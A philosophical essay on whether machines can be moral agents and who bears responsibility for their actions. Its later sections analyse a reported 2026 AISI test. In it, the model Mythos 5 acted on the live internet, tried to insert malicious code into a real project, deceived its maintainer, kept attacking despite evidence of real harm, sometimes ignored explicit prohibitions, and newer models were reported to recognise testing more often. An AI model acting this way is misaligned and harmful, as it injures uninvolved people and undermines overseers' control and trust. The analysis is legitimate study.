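Johnson had earlier argued, in a 2004 workshop paper with Powers, that artifacts can be moral agents. Brey (2014) describes the paper in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*. On their account a speed bump is an agent and a pothole is not, although both slow cars down, because somebody intended the bump to do so. They wanted to highlight how strongly the design of artifacts affects the moral character of the world. By 2006 Johnson still had that aim and kept much of the theory of intentionality, but she had come to think that talk of independent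 moral agency would work against that aim. Whether such talk makes people forget a program's makers is an empirical question that philosophers can't settle by argument alone.

Johnson agrees with Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf that designers remain answerable for what computers do, even computers that learn. But she rules out moral agency for computers in principle, whereas they argue, in the case of the self-rewriting agent, that the designer is responsible even if the machine meets all of Floridi and Sanders' conditions. Miller could co-author both papers without contradicting himself, because one can grant a premise for the sake of argument and still think it false. The group's argument is safer for anyone mainly concerned with the designer's responsibility, because if somebody built a machine with real intentions, Johnson's denial of agency would be wrong but the group's conclusion could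 still be right. Johnson's account has the advantage of including the user, whom the group leaves out when it gives the designer of a fixed-table agent "full" responsibility.

### Other tests for a moral agent

Philosophers who use other tests for moral agency also leave different amounts of responsibility with the designer. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, sets comparatively weak requirements for a machine, while Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, requires consciousness. Powers and Brey each use a different test from these.

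| | What a moral agent needs | Can a machine qualify? | What follows for designers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sullins | Independence from direct control, plus apparent intentions and an apparent sense of responsibility | Yes, without being a person | Programmers are partly responsible |
| Himma | Free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, which presuppose consciousness | Only if it is conscious | An unconscious machine cannot take any of the blame |
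| Powers | Intentional states of its own that cause it to harm or benefit others | Yes, in principle, even without consciousness | Nobody should deploy it before its judgement is good enough |
| Brey | Moral reasoning, being subject to moral expectations, and responsibility | Probably only as a "quasi-moral agent" | Human beings bear all the responsibility |

Sullins builds on Floridi and Sanders but brings back intention and responsibility in a weakened form, as things an observer has to ascribe to a robot to make sense of its behaviour. Suppose a robot nurse works without anyone controlling it, seems to act deliberately, and behaves in ways that make sense only if it believes it has a duty to its patients. In a later version of his paper, Sullins counts such a robot as a moral agent even if its beliefs are merely apparent. He adds that nobody was yet offering such a machine.

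Sullins defends this low bar against Selmer Bringsjord, who experimented with a robot called PERI. PERI's program determines whether it holds on to a globe, which stands for doing good, or drops it, which stands for doing wrong. Adding a random element would only make the outcome a matter of chance, so Bringsjord concludes that robots can never have a will of their own. Sullins answers that culture, education and brain chemistry program people too. If moral agency required free will in this strong sense, human beings might not be moral agents either. The same reply applies to Johnson's notion of intending to act.

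Sullins compares programmers to parents, who contribute to a person's moral decisions without being their only cause. He also points out that people praise both a guide dog and its trainer's skill. For machines less capable than the imagined nurse, especially in police work and war, Sullins uses the guard dog as his model, and most of the praise or blame goes to whoever decided to own and operate the machine rather than to its designer. This at least divides responsibility among people, which Johnson's triad does not. The roboticist Ronald Arkin complained that Sullins makes it needlessly complicated to assign responsibility for immoral actions. The complaint is partly justified, because a robot that only appears to have beliefs would take over part of the programmer's responsibility without being someone a victim could sensibly resent.

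Himma thinks it is irrational to blame such a robot at all. He holds that a moral agent must choose its acts freely, unlike someone whom another person has injected with a drug that causes uncontrollable rage. It must also know right from wrong, which involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a rule relevant, and applying the rule correctly in clear cases. Himma considers it reasonable to think that both requirements presuppose consciousness, though neither mentions it. He adds that praise and punishment are rational only for beings that can feel such things as pride and shame.

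A conscious computer could pass this test, so Himma leaves open a possibility that Johnson excludes. Critics dispute his inference that meeting his two requirements takes consciousness. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, lists him among those who think that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. According to MINT's announcement of the paper, she argues that an entity without consciousness could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality.

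This criticism doesn't refute Himma's point about pride and shame, but whether the point holds depends on the purpose of blame. Brey notes that some philosophers think wrongdoers deserve blame, while others value blame because it improves future conduct. A machine that feels nothing can hardly deserve blame. But if correcting it changes what it does, the correction serves its purpose whether or not the machine feels ashamed.

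Powers agrees with Johnson that a moral agent must act for reasons, but he thinks a computer could have its own reasons without being conscious. He requires more than the borrowed intentionality of a well-designed shovel handle, which is "about" the human hand only because its designer had hands in mind. Suppose a computer represents that Jones is standing at certain coordinates and that Jones is to be killed, and these representations cause it to kill him. Powers counts the computer as a moral agent if the representations are its own intentional states, but not if an electrical surge had flipped the same switches instead.

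Powers answers the objection that programmers put the representations in the computer by arguing that a child's genes and upbringing also come from outside, yet children still come to have reasons of their own. He also asks what evidence could show that a computer's internal states mean nothing to it. There may be none, but that would not show that they do mean something to it. Johnson and Powers have much the same ignorance about what goes on inside a computer, and each treats it as support for their own side. Powers makes a stronger point when he warns that efficiency may tempt people to give computers critical jobs before the machines can match the safety and moral discernment of the best human agents.

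Brey thinks people should judge a concept by its usefulness, and that a good one brings out important features of a thing without hiding others. Calling artifacts moral agents brings out their influence on human conduct, but it hides the fact that one can't argue with a speed bump as one can with a person, only rebuild or remove it. He therefore keeps the traditional meaning of "moral agent" and introduces *moral factor* for anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. If the goal is safe driving, a speed bump is a positive, intentional factor, and a pothole that happens to slow cars is an accidental one. Oil deliberately spilled on the road is a negative, intentional factor.

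Johnson's moral entities are roughly the same as Brey's intentional factors, but Brey also explains how to look for the people responsible. To judge whether a surveillance system protects privacy, one examines the cameras and software, the operators and the rules they follow, and who can get into the room where the images are kept. One can then assign responsibility to people according to what they contributed. An investigator learns more this way than from the statement that everyone acted together, though the method does not produce exact shares of responsibility.

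Brey objects to Floridi and Sanders removing responsibility from the definition of moral agency, because philosophers have traditionally tied the two closely together. He would use the term "quasi-moral agent" for a machine that can reason morally but cannot be responsible. Floridi agrees that such a machine is not responsible, so he and Brey differ here mainly over what to call it.

### A defence of the standard account in 2026

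Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), two philosophers at the University of Tehran, reach a conclusion similar to Brey's in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*. They distinguish a moral role from moral agency. A system that prompts a driver to fasten the seat belt has a moral role, and so does an algorithm that removes racial or religious discrimination from lending decisions, but having that role does not make either one a moral agent.

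They object that Floridi's criteria describe behaviour rather than action. A system that selects job applicants or diagnoses patients may interact with its surroundings, adapt and change people's lives without understanding justice or harm. They also point out that pain matters a great deal to moral judgement even though nobody feels another person's pain directly, so the difficulty of observing mental states is no reason to leave them out.

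Their objection to levels of abstraction is less convincing. They accuse Floridi of inferring that something really is a moral agent from the claim that it is one at one level, and they point out that describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker does not make it conscious. Floridi can accept this, since consciousness is not among his criteria for moral agency.

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri expect his defenders to call the standard account a human-centred prejudice. They reply that the link between agency and mind comes from analysing what an action is. They also note that the standard account denies full moral agency to some human beings, including infants and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease. That is a fair answer to the charge of favouring our own species. But their argument from the meaning of "action" will not persuade Floridi and Sanders, who dispute that a moral agent's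 actions have to come from a mind.

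## Where the positions part: levels of description, learning and design

Whether an action has to come from a mind is largely a matter of definition, and neither side has persuaded the other. They also disagree about which level of abstraction should be used to decide who is a moral agent, whether a machine can be responsible for anything if people designed it, and whether calling a machine accountable takes responsibility away from people. These disagreements are easier to make progress on, and an incident during a British government test in July 2026 bears on all three.

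### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI put seven models through a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs in total. In ten of those runs, models acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Claude model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

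In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had left internet access on deliberately and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the public could not have used the model in this form. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of the model's persistence with a difficult task.

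### Which level should decide

The people involved could observe very different things. The project's maintainer saw some accounts, some messages and a proposed code change. AISI's investigators could also see the task, the permissions and the model's written reasoning. Only Anthropic knew in detail how it had trained the model.

Floridi and Sanders would choose among these levels according to the purpose of the analysis. Their best argument is that every description of a system leaves something out, so it is better to state what one is looking at and why. A maintainer deciding whether to block an account needs to know how the account behaves, and gains little from learning who trained the model behind it. Choosing one level also doesn't rule out the others. Popa notes in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that Floridi arranges levels in a hierarchy,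 a "gradient of abstraction", so someone with a different purpose can move to a more detailed one.

Johnson agrees that the word "computer" is an abstraction, but she argues that we can pick out a computer as a separate object only by mentally detaching it from the people who make, distribute and use it, which hides them from view. She concludes that levels of description which separate a machine's behaviour from its designers and users are not relevant to the debate about moral agency.

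The July incident supports part of this. An account that covered only what Mythos 5 did would omit AISI's decision to allow internet access, and anyone relying on it would overlook one of the easiest ways to prevent a repeat. But that makes the account incomplete, not irrelevant. One can also describe a woman without mentioning the parents and teachers who shaped her, and still call her a moral agent. Johnson needs a reason why the same omission disqualifies a description of a machine, and hers is that the woman acts freely and the machine does not. Her objection to certain levels therefore depends on her argument about freedom, and won't persuade anyone who rejects that argument.

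Popa gives a better account of the designers' role. Suppose a program monitors people's mental health and, when the signs are ambiguous, overestimates the risk that a user will harm himself. To explain why it errs in that direction, we need to know both how the program works and that its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. If the program fails a patient, the designers and programmers may be responsible, and possibly also the clinicians who thought it suitable for that patient. Popa agrees with Johnson and with Grodzinsky and her co-authors that design matters here, but still allows AI systems a non-moral kind of agency.

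*Levels of abstraction and morality*, the chapter from the University of Canberra, claims that no level of abstraction is natural, and concludes that Floridi and Sanders' moral level is too artificial and too simple to be a natural characterisation of morality. But if no level is natural, being artificial is no special fault, and Floridi can reply that people choose every level. The complaint about simplicity is harder to answer, because a level with three criteria leaves out much that people ordinarily consider when they judge conduct.

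Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf later added a third level to the user's view and the designer's view. In *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (2012), they call it LoAS, the perspective of society at large. They also use the term "penumbra" for people whom a computing artifact affects through someone else's use of it. The maintainer in July belonged to the penumbra, having neither built Mythos 5 nor chosen to use it. A dispute about whether the user's or the designer's view should prevail leaves such a person out.

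Much of the disagreement would disappear if each side said what decision it wanted a level of description for. The maintainer's level is enough for deciding whether to block an account. Deciding who must answer for the attack requires a level that includes the makers and testers, as Floridi's own rule of choosing the level to suit the purpose implies. The remaining question is whether "moral agent" names a single status that a thing has regardless of anyone's purpose. If it does, one level must be the right one, and Floridi and Sanders' ways of ranking levels don't identify it.

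### A fixed table that nobody wrote

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf devised their tables in 2008, long before today's chatbots, and did not propose applying them to language models. Doing so tests how much their argument depends on whether a table can change.

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which determine how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, given some text. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to what its makers want. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed. If a user tells the model that her name is Ana and asks for her name twenty messages later, it answers correctly because the earlier messages are still part of the text it is continuing. To Ana the model has learned something, but its designer can check that no weight has changed.

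If a model's weights are its table, the table is unmodifiable while the model is in use. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's counter-claim about fixed tables would then imply that Mythos 5 is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. During training, the table is modifiable, under a procedure that people chose. When a company trains a new version, people replace one table with another.

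This classification overlooks a difference between Mythos 5 and the email filter in the earlier illustration. The filter's designer wrote its rows and could read them, whereas nobody wrote Mythos 5's weights one by one, and a designer can learn rather little from them about what the model will do next. Grodzinsky and her colleagues wanted little self-modification so that agents would stay "boringly predictable", but a table can stay fixed without being predictable. Mythos 5's weights were fixed when it attacked a stranger's project during a test, and AISI had not anticipated how far it would go.

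It is also unclear where the table ends, as it was with MENACE's beads. On long tasks, a model works from summaries of what it has done so far, and a line such as "this approach failed, so try another" works much like a row in a table. In July one agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. If summary lines count as rules, the running system has a modifiable table even though no weight ever changes, but if they count as data, the table is fixed.

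The designer's responsibility doesn't depend on whether the table counts as fixed or modifiable. Either way, Anthropic can be judged for training a model whose behaviour it could not fully predict and for letting others run it. But "full" responsibility is the wrong description, since AISI set the task and allowed the internet access.

### Designed agents and manipulated people

Even if people are responsible for making such a model, the model might still be responsible for what it does. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, in papers from 2016 and 2019, argued that artificial agents cannot be responsible for their actions, because people design them. As Gudmunsen (2025) explains in *Designing responsible agents*, they think a designed agent is like a manipulated human being, and so is not meaningfully in control of what it does.

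The comparison is persuasive. Suppose a surgeon secretly implants a bank clerk with an irresistible wish to steal. Most people would blame the surgeon for the theft. The maker of a machine seems to have even more influence over it than the surgeon has over the clerk, because the clerk had values of his own before the operation.

Gudmunsen replies that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility. Gudmunsen draws on what philosophers of free will call *design cases*, which are imagined cases of agents who seem to lack responsibility because someone designed them. In a typical case, a being with perfect foresight assembles an embryo so that the woman who grows from it will one day commit a particular theft. She has an ordinary childhood, thinks about what to do, and commits the theft.

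One possible response is that she is responsible, because she can weigh reasons as well as any other thief and the designer's plan does not reduce that ability. Another is that her history matters, so she is responsible only if she had a fair chance to question the values she grew up with. Engineers would have to build a machine with the right abilities and, if history counts too, make sure it develops in the right way. Gudmunsen concludes that people can design responsible agents, but that how difficult this is depends on which response to the design cases one accepts.

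Gudmunsen's side gains support from a comparison with a second thief who is exactly like the first, except that her embryo came about by chance. It is hard to see how one of them could be in control of her theft and the other not. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that neither is in control, but the second thief is an ordinary person, so that answer would cast doubt on everyone's responsibility.

Manipulation also fits the July incident rather badly. The surgeon wanted the theft, whereas AISI treats the attack as a failure of *alignment*, meaning the model did not reliably act as people intended. That looks more like an upbringing that went wrong than an implanted wish. Hakli and Mäkelä can still say that an agent may lack control even if nobody planned the result.

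Investigators can study control directly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation for AISI. When the model's working summary contained extensive evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When asked separately in the same circumstances, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. An explicit instruction in the summary not to attack was much more effective, but the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

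The model therefore responded to a prohibition much more reliably than to the prospect of harming someone. On any theory that requires a responsible agent to act on moral reasons, this is evidence that Mythos 5 is not responsible, and it would count equally against a machine that nobody had designed. The simulations covered only one kind of task, and a later model might do better. Philosophers have to settle by argument, not experiment, whether an agent's history matters in addition to its abilities. The example of the two thieves gives Gudmunsen the stronger case so far.

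### Whether an accountable machine leaves a gap

If the machine is not responsible, people may not be either. In 2004, the year of Floridi and Sanders' paper, Andreas Matthias argued that computing was opening a *responsibility gap*, because as machines become more complex and people lose direct control over them, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for what the machines do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of responsibility agree that a person must have had some control over the outcome, been able to know what might follow, and acted freely. A machine that learns as it operates is the clearest case of the gap, because even its programmers may not understand how it reaches its decisions.

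Floridi's distinction between accountability and responsibility can seem to formalize the responsibility gap. The machine is accountable but cannot be blamed, and its makers cannot be blamed either if they could not foresee the harm.

Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) answers Matthias directly. If a responsibility gap ever opens, it will be because people decided to deploy machines without knowing how they will behave, and to do without practices that assign responsibility to anyone. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's best argument also appeals to the decision to release an unpredictable machine. Both arguments work only if people could see that they were taking a risk.

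How much a person can foresee changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts the case of a programmer who released an early computer worm that copied itself much faster than he had expected. At the time, it was debatable whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept surprise as an excuse today. AISI's position in July was somewhat similar. Tests with open internet access were common practice, but AISI admits that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models became more capable. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was less forgiving. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American. Whichever judgement is fairer to AISI, the next organisation to do the same will have no excuse. Matthias's gap is therefore widest the first time something goes wrong.

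Miller led a collective attempt to state who is responsible for computing artifacts. It began, according to Miller (2011), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, at a workshop of philosophers, computer scientists, practitioners and lawyers in March 2010. The result, known as "The Rules", had five rules by its 27th version, which Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf printed in 2012:

1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with others who do the same and with those who knowingly use it.
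2. This shared responsibility is "not a zero-sum game". Nobody's share shrinks simply because more people become involved, and each person answers for the effects that he or she could reasonably foresee.
3. People who knowingly use an artifact are responsible for that use.
4. To act responsibly, all these people must make a reasonable effort to consider the social and technical system around the artifact.
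5. People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive its users about it or its foreseeable effects.

Under The Rules, sharing responsibility thus doesn't reduce anyone's part in it, just as two people who plan a burglary together are each fully guilty. Rule 2 suits disasters such as the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and a bad interface all played a part, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person. Under Rule 2, none of the people at fault could excuse themselves by pointing out that many others were also at fault. Compensation is different, because a court that awards a family a fixed sum has to divide the payment among those responsible.

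Rule 2 does not fully answer Matthias. It concerns what happens when more people are involved, and doesn't mention a machine that is itself accountable. It also limits each person's responsibility to effects they could reasonably foresee, while Matthias is worried about effects that nobody could foresee. Answering him also requires the argument about the decision to deploy, with some help from Rule 4.

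By late 2012 more than 50 people from nine countries had signed The Rules, including Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf. Anyone could sign, including ordinary users, but the signers knew computing from the developer's side. The agreement of so many specialists gives The Rules some support, though three of them had already defended much the same position in 2008. The Rules also did not belong to any organisation that could enforce them. Grodzinsky and her co-authors call it ironic that most software developers disclaim all warranties, even for a product's intended use.

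The July incident helps show whether treating a machine as the source of an action excuses the people involved. The investigators wrote freely about what Mythos 5 did and why. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that it probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", because its unsound arguments always favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was a simulated character and the attack was therefore acceptable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already identified the same fault, along with a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. Both organisations still discussed what people had done wrong and changed it.

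| | What they controlled | What they explained or corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The maintainer | Whether to accept the code | Refused it |
| AISI | The task, internet access and monitoring | Stopped the runs, published two reports, tightened internet access and began introducing live monitoring |
| Anthropic | The model's training | Published its own assessment, and changed its alignment and security practices |
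| Mythos 5 | Its actions during each run | Gave reasons when asked, many of them unsound |

Mythos 5 was accountable in Floridi's sense because it was the source of the attack. In the everyday sense, an accountable party can also explain its actions, which the model did badly, so people had to explain them instead. Anthropic attributed this incident and three earlier ones partly to a failure of operational security. AISI (2026) insisted that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, so testers have a duty to prevent harm even when the model is at fault.

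Johnson feared that talk of machine agency would make people forget the humans behind the machine. That did not happen here, but the two organisations involved were experts under public scrutiny and had good reason to keep those humans in mind. Researchers could test her fear more fairly by giving readers one of two accounts of the same incident, one describing the model as an agent and the other as a tool, and comparing how much blame readers assign to its makers.

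The people involved have not finished explaining the conduct. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside AISI's October report. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about why newer models behave better. In AISI's wider set of simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic's own simulations showed a smaller fall in severely harmful actions, from roughly 80% to about 30%.

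Better training may account for the improvement. But the newer models also recognise more often that someone is testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the change was due to that. They lacked the detailed information about the training that Anthropic has. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for further review.
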